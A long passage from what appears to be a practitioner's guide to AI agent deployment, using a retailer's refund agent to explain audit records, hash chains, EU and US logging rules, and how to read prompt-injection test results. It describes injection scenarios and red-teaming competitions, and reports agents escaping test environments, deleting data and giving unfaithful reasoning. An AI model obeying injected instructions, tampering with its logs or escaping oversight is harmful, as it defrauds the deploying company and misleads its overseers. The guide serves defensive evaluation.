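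Koch and Wellbrock propose a similar minimum for any action that changes something outside the agent. Their list also includes a reference to the state of the world when the agent decided, such as a snapshot of the budget that a purchasing agent consulted. If the warehouse scanned the missing coat in December, an investigator who looked only at the current database would conclude that the November refund had been correct.

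Koch and Wellbrock also describe an agent that does pause for approval, but whose software saves the approval without linking it to the approver or what they saw. The purchase may have been proper, but nobody can prove it. For refunds that need a manager's approval, the retailer should therefore save the manager's identity, the amount and order approved, and the facts on the manager's screen. Koch and Wellbrock present their list as a design test, not a standard. They predict that companies with complete records will spend less on resolving disputes, but nobody has tested this.

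### How OpenTelemetry carries the data

The fields of a record come from several programs, including the agent's software, the warehouse system and the payment software. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for following a piece of work through such programs, and IMDA suggests connecting agent monitoring to it.

A "trace" covers one job, such as dealing with one email. It consists of "spans", one for each step. A span has a name, a start and end time, an identifier of its own, the identifier of its parent span, and any number of attributes, which are labelled values such as "amount: 80.00". The coat refund would look like this:

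- Handle email 70318
  - Ask the model what to do
  - Look up return 2086
  - Ask the model what to do next
  - Issue refund of 80 euros

The first line is the parent of the four indented steps. When the agent's software calls the payment software, it sends the identifiers of the trace and the current span with the request. The payment software attaches them to its own spans, so an investigator can later fit the spans from both programs into one trace. OpenTelemetry has standard names for common attributes such as the model and the tool. The retailer would add its own names for the version of the refund rules and the manager's approval.

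Two common settings make traces unsuitable as audit records. Many companies keep only a sample of their traces, which is enough to diagnose a slow website. If the retailer kept one in ten, it probably wouldn't have the trace for the coat. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, software should also leave out prompts and replies by default, because they can contain personal data. The retailer would have to keep every payment trace and decide where to store the prompts and replies.

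OpenTelemetry also doesn't stop anyone from editing a trace after the company has stored it.

### Showing that nobody has changed the record

IMDA advises companies to make sure nobody can delete the record of a failure. The retailer can start by storing its records where neither the agent nor the team that runs it can change them. It can also use a hash chain to detect changes.

A hash is a number that a program calculates from a piece of data. In a hash chain, the program calculates each entry's hash from that entry's data and the previous entry's hash. In a toy version for three refunds, the program multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the refund amount, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. For the first refund, it uses zero as the previous hash.

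| Entry | Refund | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 euros | 31 × 0 + 80 = 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 45 euros | 31 × 80 + 45 = 2,525 | 531 |
| 3 | 95 euros | 31 × 531 + 95 = 16,556 | 604 |

An employee who wants the first refund to look smaller changes 80 to 30. The stored hash, 80, no longer matches, so he replaces it with 30. He then has to change the second entry's hash from 531 to 975, because 31 × 30 + 45 is 975, and the third entry's from 604 to 410. The forged chain is now consistent. Anyone who can rewrite the whole log can do this, and the forgery can be detected only if someone else has a copy of the original final hash, 604. The retailer should therefore send the latest hash to its outside auditor every night.

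Tampering can easily go undetected in the toy calculation, because changing the first two refunds to 79 and 76 euros leaves the second hash, and so the third, unchanged. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which work on the full text of the entry and are designed to make it impractical to find another text with the same hash.

The chain can show that the entries haven't changed since the auditor received the hash, but not that they were true or that the log is complete. If the agent's software had wrongly written "scan matches order 4471", the chain would have preserved the error. A refund that bypassed the logging software leaves no gap in the chain, and an entry deleted before the nightly copy leaves a shorter chain that still passes verification. To find missing entries, the retailer needs a list that someone else made. If the payment company counts 9,214 refunds in a month and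 the log contains 9,213, the retailer knows to look for one missing entry.

Terminal 3's payroll agent has a more elaborate design. The hardware that enforces its limits is a "trusted execution environment", a protected part of a computer that other software on the machine can't read or alter. According to IMDA's case study, the system writes every step, including the actions it blocked, to a ledger that outsiders can check cryptographically. The hardware also authenticates the record, so an investigator doesn't have to rely only on the word of the people who run the software.

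Blocked actions are a valuable part of this record because the company needs to know if the agent tried to transfer more than the ceiling, even though no money was lost. The case study calls the ledger "tamper-proof", but the design alone can't establish that, and the study reports no attempt to break the ledger. The ledger also has the same limit as the toy chain. If an employee submits a forged taxi receipt that meets the rules, the ledger will accurately record a payment that the company should not have made.

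### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. They take effect with the Act's other rules for those systems, in December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Whoever designs the system, in practice the provider | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months |
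| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months |

The Act allows other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, to change the six-month period. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

Article 12 requires logs to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and to help the provider and deployer monitor the system in use. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. A company with a hiring agent has no such list to follow, so it could keep its logs for the required time and still be unable to explain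 why the agent rejected someone.

The six-month minimum is also short. An applicant whom the agent turns down in January 2028 might complain in September, two months after the minimum ends. The company could argue that it was entitled to delete the log, but it would then have little evidence to defend itself. The duty to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose is a good reason to keep them longer than six months.

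When a vendor hosts the agent, the deployer's duty covers only the logs "under its control", not those that only the vendor has. The vendor has its own duty to keep its logs, but neither article by itself entitles the deployer to a copy.

The retailer will have these duties for the agent that ranks job applicants, but not for the refund agent.

### What US agencies ask for

In October, NIST, NSA and CISA issued guidance on agent incidents that sets out ten voluntary practices. The guidance uses "super intelligence (SI)" to mean AI. The practices are primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though the agencies add that some may also suit companies that deploy such agents. Over the preceding summer, several AI companies had disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations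 (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

Under the three practices that directly concern evidence, organisations should monitor for unexpected activity, validate and secure the monitors, and collect, retain and analyse evidence when they respond to an incident. The agencies also tell organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. An agent that has access to its own log might therefore be able to change it, which is another reason for the retailer to keep the records where the agent can't access them.

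The definitions in the guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA are useful even to a company outside its main audience. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies or controls. An unauthorised payment can qualify, but if the agent made it because of a prompt injection, the agencies count the payment as instructed by the attacker and don't treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. Two identical payments can therefore fall into different categories, and a company can tell them apart only if it has recorded the input and its source. The guidance also covers near-misses, which a company can study only if it logs the actions that its controls stopped.

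More guidance may follow. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces a report on a May meeting, lists evidence collection and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work.

In a memo on 3 December, Attorney General Todd Blanche directed federal prosecutors to assess whether a company's records give a reliable account of what people instructed, decided and did around its use of AI, and of what the system did. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, notes that the memo creates no new legal obligations and does not prescribe how companies keep records. A company under investigation would still be better off with records that give such an account.

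### Chains of agents and vendors that keep their logs

Records are hardest to connect when work passes from one agent to another. Suppose the refund agent asks a tracking agent whether a parcel has arrived. The tracking agent asks an agent run by the courier, which replies that it has. If the tracking agent logs only "parcel arrived", an investigator will think the retailer's own system confirmed the delivery.

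Each agent in the chain should record the trace identifier, its parent action, the exact task it received and who sent it. It should also record the person's original request, because an unauthorised task can look authorised in a sub-agent's own log. The courier will probably not share its internal records, in which case the retailer should keep the exact question and answer and mark the answer as outside data. A span can have only one parent, so if a refund depends on answers from two agents, the software should use OpenTelemetry's "links" to connect the refund's span to both.

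If a vendor withholds its logs, the retailer has a similar gap in its records, but for a whole agent. Even without a contractual right to the logs, the retailer can record everything that passes between the agent and the retailer's own systems. IMDA suggests doing this at the servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard format for connecting agents to tools. The retailer would then know what the agent looked up and what it paid, but not which model version or instructions it used, or what it had read elsewhere.

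Vendors have some legitimate reasons to refuse. Their instructions may be trade secrets, and their logs may contain other customers' data. One compromise is for the vendor to keep the text of the agent's instructions but give the retailer a hash of it with each action. In a dispute, the vendor shows the text to an independent auditor, who can check that it produces the same hash. If a vendor refuses even this, the retailer could let the agent draft refunds but not pay them.

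The same problem arises with the company that runs the model. According to Darinor's company blog post *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), OpenAI keeps data sent through its API for 30 days by default, and keeps none for customers with "zero data retention" terms. A finance department that asks in January about a refund from November would be too late. Darinor recommends using the software around the model to record everything, because every input and tool call passes through that software. The retailer's in-house team already controls it.

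### When the stated reasoning is wrong

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but IMDA warns that this may not be a faithful explanation of the action, citing Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). In that study, researchers put hints about the answer into test questions and, when a model used a hint, checked whether its written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both models are now old, so the figures may not hold for current ones, but a company can't assume that a newer model's written reasoning is complete.

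Explanations that an agent gives afterwards are even weaker evidence. The founder of PocketOS called his coding agent's list of broken rules a confession, but the model generated it in response to an accusation. The log of the deletion request was much better evidence.

Stated reasoning can still be a useful lead. Google and Singapore's government tested an agent that filled in applications for social assistance, and it often included personal details that the application didn't need. IMDA reports that, in its reasoning, the agent sometimes treated these details as relevant and sometimes assumed it had to pass on all the information it had. This gave the testers something specific to change in the instructions. If the change works, the explanation was probably accurate enough.

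The retailer can test an explanation in the same way. Suppose the agent approves a refund and its reasoning mentions only a valid scan, but the customer's email contains the sentence "Our manager has already agreed to this." The team reruns the case in a test copy, 20 times with the sentence and 20 times without it. If the agent pays 18 times with the sentence and once without it, the sentence almost certainly influenced the decision, even though the agent's reasoning doesn't mention it. If it pays 11 times with the sentence and 9 times without it, the result is inconclusive. The team can run this test only if it has kept the full input and can still use the same model version, so an incomplete record also removes the best way to check the agent's explanation.

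### How much to keep

Storage is rarely a good reason for the retailer to keep less. If each of its 10,000 emails a month takes six steps, and each step needs 40 kilobytes of text, the full record is 2.4 gigabytes a month, which fits on a cheap memory stick. A company with thousands of coding agents working all day would have far more to store, and might reasonably keep full detail only for actions that change something. IMDA advises prioritizing high-risk activities such as financial transactions and database changes.

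Reading the records costs much more than storing them. At two minutes per case, someone at the retailer would need 333 hours a month to read them all. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told Congress in October that the volume of data had led leading AI companies to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models in test environments. Johnson reports that the US guidance cautions against relying on AI systems alone. The retailer can have software compare every refund with the warehouse and payment records, and have people read the mismatches and a random sample of the rest.

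Privacy is the strongest argument for keeping less. A customer may mention that she is returning shoes because of an operation on her foot, and a full record would preserve this long after anyone needed it. A thief could also steal any copy of the record. EU data protection law lets companies keep personal data only as long as they need it for their purpose. Customers can ask a company to delete their data, but it may refuse if it needs the data for a legal duty or claim.

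Terminal 3 limits the problem by never giving its payroll agent salaries or bank details. The agent works with reference codes, and the protected environment does the calculations. This suits payroll, where the data is in columns. The refund agent has to read free-form letters from customers, so the retailer can replace the bank details with a code but not the story about the foot.

Zero data retention terms, which Robinson reports the Justice Department's memo specifically mentions, cover only the model provider's copy. The retailer can ask the provider to keep nothing and still keep its own record, which leaves customers' data in fewer places and the evidence under the retailer's control. If neither keeps a record, customers' privacy is protected, but the retailer can't explain how it treated them.

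Removing an email from an entry would break the hash chain, so the retailer can store the email separately and put only its hash in the chain. The chain then remains valid after the retailer deletes the email. The retailer should add a long random number to each email before hashing it, and delete that number along with the email. Otherwise, someone could work out what a short deleted email said by hashing guesses until one matched.

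The retailer might then settle on periods like these:

| Material | How long to keep it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amount, order, rule version, permission, approval and payment number | As long as accounting law requires | Short, and needed for the books anyway |
| Emails, model inputs and tool results | Six months, or until an open dispute ends | Needed to reconstruct a decision, but full of personal data |
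| Stated reasoning | The same six months | Useful for debugging, weak as evidence |
| Timing data on ordinary steps | 30 days, sampled | Needed only to find slow or faulty software |

These periods are a matter of judgement, and a retailer whose customers often complain after eight months should choose a longer one. It can find out whether the records are good enough by trying to use them. *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026) explains that the US cybersecurity agency's logging guidance for federal bodies focuses on whether an agency can use its logs when it is attacked. Once a month, the retailer could give an internal auditor the number of a five-month-old refund and ask for an account of it by the end of the day, without help from the team that built the agent.

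## Attack tests: what they measure and how to read the numbers

Finance's last question was whether anyone had tried to get a refund without returning a coat, and how many times. Deliberately trying this is an attack test, an adversarial evaluation in which a tester plays an attacker. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wanted.

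Companies run several other checks that people confuse with attack tests:

| Check | At the retailer | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Capability benchmark | Give the agent 500 ordinary refund requests and count the correct decisions | The agent can do the job |
| Quality testing | Try misspelt order numbers, empty emails and a slow warehouse system | The agent copes with foreseeable faults |
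| Penetration test | Try to break into the servers, steal passwords or exploit faulty code | The testers found no way in through the software |
| Audit | Compare the records with the rules, and confirm that the 200-euro limit is in place | People followed the agreed arrangements |
| Attack test | Write emails meant to obtain money for goods that never came back | These attackers couldn't redirect the agent |

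Penetration tests are the easiest to confuse with attack tests, because both involve someone trying to cause harm. But an attack on an agent can succeed without any faulty code. For example, a thief emails a public address, and the agent reads the email as it should and uses its valid permissions to pay him. An exploit of ordinary code also tends to work every time until a programmer fixes the flaw, whereas an email that fools a model may work once in ten tries, and no patch can rule out every email like it. Testers therefore report how often attacks succeed as well as listing faults.

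An attack success rate should be read alongside a capability result, because an agent that refused every refund would score zero. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering 19 models and 41,824 attack runs, found that strengthening the agent's instructions was the most effective single defence. The effect of this defence on the agents' ordinary work varied by model, so the retailer would have to check that honest customers still get their refunds.

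### The parts of an attack test

NIST's draft taxonomy from November classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. To interpret a test result, a reader also needs the number of tries, the environment and the rule for counting a success. Changing any of these can change the attack success rate, even if the agent stays the same.

The attacker's goal should be a specific event, such as an 80-euro refund for a coat the customer still has. Goals that look criminal can make an agent seem safer than it is, because a model may refuse them when it recognises the harm but still obey a stranger who asks for something that looks innocent. For this reason, the Google DeepMind study *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) used goals that were mostly harmless but unrelated to the user's request. In one scenario,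 the user books a tutoring session and the attacker tries to make the agent record a blood pressure reading. This matters for the refund agent because paying refunds is its normal work and doesn't look malicious.

The tester then has to decide what the attacker knows and can reach. A customer can email the agent but can't read its instructions, while a former employee might remember the refund limit and how the scan check works. A customer can also read the agent's answer and write back, which many tests don't allow. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study from Cisco, tested models with single messages and with longer conversations, and the two methods ranked the models differently.

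Emails cost almost nothing, so a thief could send hundreds, although 50 from one address might alert the staff. If a test tried each attack only once, the retailer would learn little about what a patient thief could do.

The test environment should copy the whole system but use pretend money. If the copy lacks the payment software's scan check, the agent will look more dangerous than it is. If it lacks the courier's tracking pages, the test will miss one route by which an attacker's text can reach the agent.

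The attack success rate can depend heavily on what counts as a success. Suppose testers send 200 attack emails. The agent promises a refund in 30 cases and sends a payment request in 12, and the payment software releases the money in one. By these three counts, the success rate is 15%, 6% or 0.5%. The retailer should know all three, because it may have to honour a false promise, as Air Canada did.

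### Fixed attacks and attacks made for the target

Many tests use a fixed set of attacks written earlier, often for a different model. In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured how much this affects results. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes experiments with AgentDojo, an open-source set of tests for indirect prompt injection in simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks.

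The agent ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, which was then among the most resistant models in AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, messaging and banking settings, which the testers had not used in development.

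That model and its rates are now out of date. The method still matters, because anyone who had seen only the 11% figure would have badly underestimated what a determined attacker could do.

Newer models resist old attacks much better. By mid-2025, according to Kurakin and colleagues, the fixed attacks in early benchmarks no longer worked on leading models. Human attackers have also become less successful. By autumn 2026, fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from a public competition run by Gray Swan worked on recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

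The Google researchers then built a stronger attacker from 16 AI agents in eight teams, which share notes, look up one another's best attempts and have up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios. The table gives the proportion of scenarios in which this attacker found a working attack within 150 tries. The researchers had switched off the Gemini models' outside defences, so these results are for the models alone.

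| Model under attack | Gemini 3.8 Flash as attacker | Gemini 4 Argon as attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% |

A low attack success rate alone doesn't show whether the model is strong or the attacker was weak. Gemini 4 Argon appeared immune until the researchers used a better attacker, which succeeded in 34% of the scenarios when given all 320 tries. OpenAI reports a similar difference for the older GPT-5.1. Its automated attacker, GPT-Red, found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, while human testers had managed 13%.

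Passing a fixed set of attack tests doesn't prove that an agent will resist later attacks. The retailer might save 200 attack emails from August and send them again in December. If they all fail, the team knows that those attacks still don't work, which is useful after a model update. But this test doesn't show how the agent would handle a new email from a thief who has studied its replies.

### What the competitions counted

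Public competitions avoid some of the problems of a fixed set of attacks, because people adapt their attacks to the model they are targeting. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, which Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, competing for $171,800 in prizes. In the 44 scenarios, they tried to make the models do things such as leak private data or take a forbidden action through simulated tools.

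More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. Gray Swan put the rates for individual models between 1.47% and 6.49%. Yet the participants made every model fail in every scenario at least once. A company that handles mail from the public has to consider both how often a typical attempt succeeds and what a large crowd can achieve with a month and the incentive of a prize.

Indirect attacks, hidden in data that the agent read, succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for attacks made directly in the chat. The study's average for both kinds is 12.7%, far above 3.4%, so these averages must come from a different calculation. Readers should check what each percentage is based on before comparing them.

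*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models across 41 scenarios, using only indirect attacks. Participants could try an attack and see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Removing duplicates left about 272,000 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes, so the success rate is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. The paper's rates for each model are per attempt, and range from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results.

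Most attacks also had to stay hidden from the user to count as successes. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker's message makes the assistant mark an important deadline notice as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user sees a normal summary and misses the deadline. For most scenarios, software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final answer revealed the attack.

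This rule lowers the reported rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those cases also passed the check on the final answer, so its reported rate is 8.5%. Opus 4.5's reported rate is 0.5%, and only about 24% of its harmful actions passed that check, so it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts.

The retailer should instead count every wrong payment as a loss, even if the refund agent admits it in its answer, because the thief is the one reading that answer and he won't report it. The retailer can record separately whether the agent's note on the case would have alerted the staff.

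Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating their rates as measures of security in real use. Participants could read the whole conversation before the attack and knew the exact action they had to trigger, advantages that real attackers usually lack. They also had only one turn, and they spread their efforts unevenly. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* still recommends competitions for comparing models and learning what dedicated attackers can find.

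The researchers also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, a weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. The organisers have published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. If the retailer's agent runs on a closed model and the team tests it with these attacks, the agent will probably get an excellent score and the team will learn almost nothing from it.

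The organisers intended to hold further rounds every quarter, with new scenarios and models. Their newer benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, according to the news site TechFeed. Anthropic switched to it from the 2025 challenge's benchmark in its testing because Claude models had come close to a perfect score on the old one.

### From one try to many

A thief needs to succeed only once. Let *p* be the chance that a single try succeeds. If the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next, all *k* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

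1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 0.5%, the probability that a hundred tries all fail is 0.995^100, or about 0.61. The thief has about a 39% chance of getting through at least once, so the attack can still be worth trying if emails are free.

However, repeated tries are rarely independent. CAISI tested five attack goals, and the average success rate was 57%. When it tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. If each try had been independent with a 57% chance of success, the formula would give 1 − 0.43^25, or almost 100%.

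To take an invented example, the gap would appear if four of the five attacks worked 71.25% of the time and the fifth never worked. The average success rate for one try would be 57%. After 25 tries at each, the four would almost certainly have succeeded and the fifth would not, which gives 80%. If someone picked one of the five at random and the first try failed, the chance of success on the second would drop from 57% to 38%, because the chance of having picked the attack that never works would have risen from 20% to about 47%. The tries aren't independent, because the result of one changes the odds of the next. CAISI's real rates were different, but they also varied widely from goal to goal.

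Later tests show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's results for that 2025 model after 1, 10 and 100 tries. TechFeed reports results on the newer benchmark for two 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

| Test | Success in one try | Number of tries | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's five goals | 57% | 25 | Almost 100% | 80% |
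| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates attack success in every row, especially when there are many tries. This is expected when an average mixes easy and hard targets, because repeated tries soon break the easy ones and leave only the hard ones.

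An attacker who learns from failures can succeed more often over many tries than a constant chance per try would predict. Against Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker in Kurakin and colleagues' study succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 tries and 34% within 320. If every try had had the same chance of success, 13% after 150 tries would have become only about 26% after 320. With 100 scenarios, some of this difference could be luck. But the attacking agents read each other's notes and build on the best attempts, so their later tries are probably better than their early ones.

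A thief who sends the retailer the same email a hundred times will probably do worse than the formula predicts, while one who reads each refusal and rewrites his story may do better. The retailer can't reliably calculate the second thief's chances from a single-try rate, so testers have to give their attacker many tries and let him adapt.

### When every attack fails

Suppose the testers send 300 different attack emails and the agent resists them all. The measured attack success rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. If it were 1%, the chance that all 300 attacks would fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If it were 0.5%, the chance would be about 22%, so the result would not be unusual.

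When *n* independent tries all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 tries, the limit is 1%, so the retailer can't rule out a rate of 0.5%. At that rate, a thief with 100 independent tries would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

A public challenge in 2026 produced a much longer run of failed attacks. People emailed an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and tried to make it reveal a secret. The programmer Willison (2026) reports 6,000 failed attempts. He takes this as a sign that the AI companies' training is working, but still wouldn't use such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage.

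By the 3/*n* rule, 6,000 failed attempts are consistent with a success rate of up to 0.05%. The rule assumes independent attempts, but participants in a public challenge often reuse the same few ideas. If most of them did so here, the results are equivalent to far fewer than 6,000 independent attempts.

The rule also covers only attacks like those in the test. If the retailer's testers send one email 300 times, they learn very little about other emails. If they send 300 different stories about lost parcels, they still learn nothing about instructions hidden on a courier's tracking page. Finance should therefore ask which kinds of attack the testers tried, as well as how many attempts they made.

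### One average for unequal harms

CAISI's five goals ranged from sending an unknown address a harmless email to stealing the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average of 57% gives both the same weight. CAISI points out that data theft deserves attention even where its success rate is low, because the damage is much greater.

For the refund agent, an average could make a change for the worse look like an improvement. In this invented example, the team compares two models by sending each the same number of attacks of three kinds:

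| What the attacker obtains | Cost to the retailer | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wording of the refund rules | 1 euro | 40% | 10% |
| A promise of money that the rules don't allow | 80 euros | 4% | 4% |
| Another customer's order history | 5,000 euros | 1% | 4% |
| **Average success rate** | | **15%** | **6%** |
| **Expected cost of one attack of each kind** | | **53.60 euros** | **203.30 euros** |

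The new model more than halves the average success rate but nearly quadruples the expected cost. The retailer's costs are guesses, particularly the 5,000 euros, and someone could reasonably choose different ones. But using the plain average is also a choice, since it counts a leaked rule and a leaked order history as equally bad.

Weighted costs depend on how often each kind of attack occurs, which a test can't measure. For example, thieves may be much more interested in the money than in the refund rules. The team should therefore report the separate rates as well as the weighted total to whoever accepts the residual risk.

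### The model's score and the deployed agent's score

Model providers now publish figures on prompt injection in their system cards. It is tempting to look up the model behind the refund agent and treat its rate as the agent's. But the same model can have very different rates in different settings:

| Model and date of the figures | Higher rate | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 17.8% for one try through a graphical interface, without safeguards | 0% over 200 tries in a restricted coding setting |
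| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | 31.5% per try in a browser, without safeguards | 0.5% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 2.0% within 15 tries on Gray Swan's benchmark | 0% across 129 browser scenarios |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | 3.77% for instructions hidden in outside content | About 0.05% for direct attacks in the chat |

VentureBeat reported the figures for Opus 4.6 and later for Opus 4.8. The Opus 5 results come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and the GPT-5.6 results come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

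The rates can't be used to rank providers, because each provider chose its own attacks and settings. The units can also differ. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks, where higher is better. That would be a failure rate of 3.7%, but a buyer who compared 0.963 with Anthropic's 0.5% without reading the definitions could easily mistake it for a failure rate below 1%.

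Models have still improved. On Gray Swan's newer benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 tries 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. In September, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on the external benchmark for indirect attacks. Anthropic has since released newer models, described in its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so a buyer in December should look for figures on the exact version on offer.

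The zero for Opus 5 in the browser is impressive, but it doesn't show that attacks never work. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample, the true share of scenarios in which the attacks work could be as high as about 2.3%. However, Anthropic chose the scenarios, and none of them included the retailer's refund tool.

The refund agent could be safer than its model. If an email tricks the model into requesting an 80-euro refund for a coat that was never returned, the payment software finds no warehouse scan and rejects the request. The attack would count as a success in a test of the model alone, but as a failure in a test of the whole system that counts payments. The retailer wants both success rates, because the model's rate shows how often the payment software has to stop an attack.

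The agent could also be less safe than the published figures indicate. Safeguards that Anthropic tested in its own browser agent may not come with the model when the retailer buys it through a cloud platform. The retailer could add its own filter, but *INFUSE* found that filters designed for chat conversations worked poorly on instructions hidden in an agent's surroundings. The payment software checks only payments, so the scan check won't stop the agent if an email persuades it to send a stranger another customer's order history.

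The retailer therefore needs a rate for its own agent, from a test that includes the agent's instructions, tools, permissions and filters. That rate can change even if the model stays the same. For example, if the team lets the agent open photos that customers attach to their emails, an attacker can hide instructions in a photo, which the earlier test emails would not have covered.

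## Where adversarial evaluation belongs in a deployment

The retailer's framework relies on the refund agent to follow the refund rules, the payment software to hold any refund above 200 euros, managers to refuse bad requests, and the records to be good enough to reconstruct a payment. The main argument for adversarial evaluation is that ordinary use seldom tests these safeguards, so the retailer can't know whether they work until someone tries to break them.

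Customers unintentionally test some of the controls. They ask for refunds on unscanned parcels every day, so a fault in the scan check would probably show up within a week. But two refund requests for the same order rarely arrive in the same second. If they do, and the payment software reads the order's refund total before recording either payment, it will read zero both times and release 150 euros twice. The retailer could miss this flaw for years, until a thief looked for it. Similarly, PocketOS's access token had been able to delete data ever since the founder created it, but using it to manage web domains would never have revealed that.

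A year without known losses is also weak evidence, because successful fraud often looks like ordinary business. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether a company's agents are ready for use, similarly argues that logs can prove what happened but not, by themselves, that a limit held. If a log shows no unapproved payment above 200 euros, the software may have blocked every request for one, or there may have been no requests.

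Adversarial evaluation is most useful where the result depends on a model's judgement, a person's attention or several programs working together. Where a control is a few lines of code that compare a refund with the limit, an engineer who reads them may learn more than a tester who sends a thousand emails. Adversarial evaluation can't settle whether 200 euros is a sensible limit or whether the refund rules are fair.

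Adversarial testing doesn't replace controls. If one attack email in fifty obtains a refund during testing, such emails will keep obtaining refunds until the team changes the agent, its permissions or the payment software.

Sceptics are right that tests can't prove an agent is safe, and Janssen says that findings from his own red-teaming method don't establish safety, compliance or legality. But the retailer needs to decide how much money to put within the agent's reach, and it can do that without proof. One successful attack would help it a lot with that decision, while 300 failed attacks would justify only a modest increase in confidence.

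### Seven points at which to test

A single test before launch soon goes out of date, because the agent, the systems around it and the attackers all change. The retailer could test at these seven points:

| When | What to test | Who tests | What stops or narrows the deployment | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model | Each candidate in a rough copy of the agent, with attacks and honest emails | The agent team | Attacks work much more often than on a rival that does the job as well | Model versions, settings and both scores |
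| Threat modelling | Each route from outside text to a harmful action | The agent team and security staff | A route to a serious loss that no enforced limit blocks | Each route and the control meant to block it |
| Release decision | The whole system, including managers and records | Security staff or outsiders, reporting to internal audit | A payment gets past a limit, or the remaining risk is too high | Attacks, tries, successes, the decision and its conditions |
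| Staged rollout | Real cases, with some planted attacks | Customer service and security staff | A type of error that the earlier tests missed | Errors found and the reason for each expansion |
| Change of model, prompt or tool | Saved attacks, honest emails and new attacks on the changed part | The agent team, plus the release testers for large changes | An old attack works again, or honest customers get worse service | The change, with results before and after it |
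| Fixed intervals | New attacks, approvals, the stop switch and an old refund's records | People who didn't build the agent | A control that used to work has failed | Results beside the previous round's |
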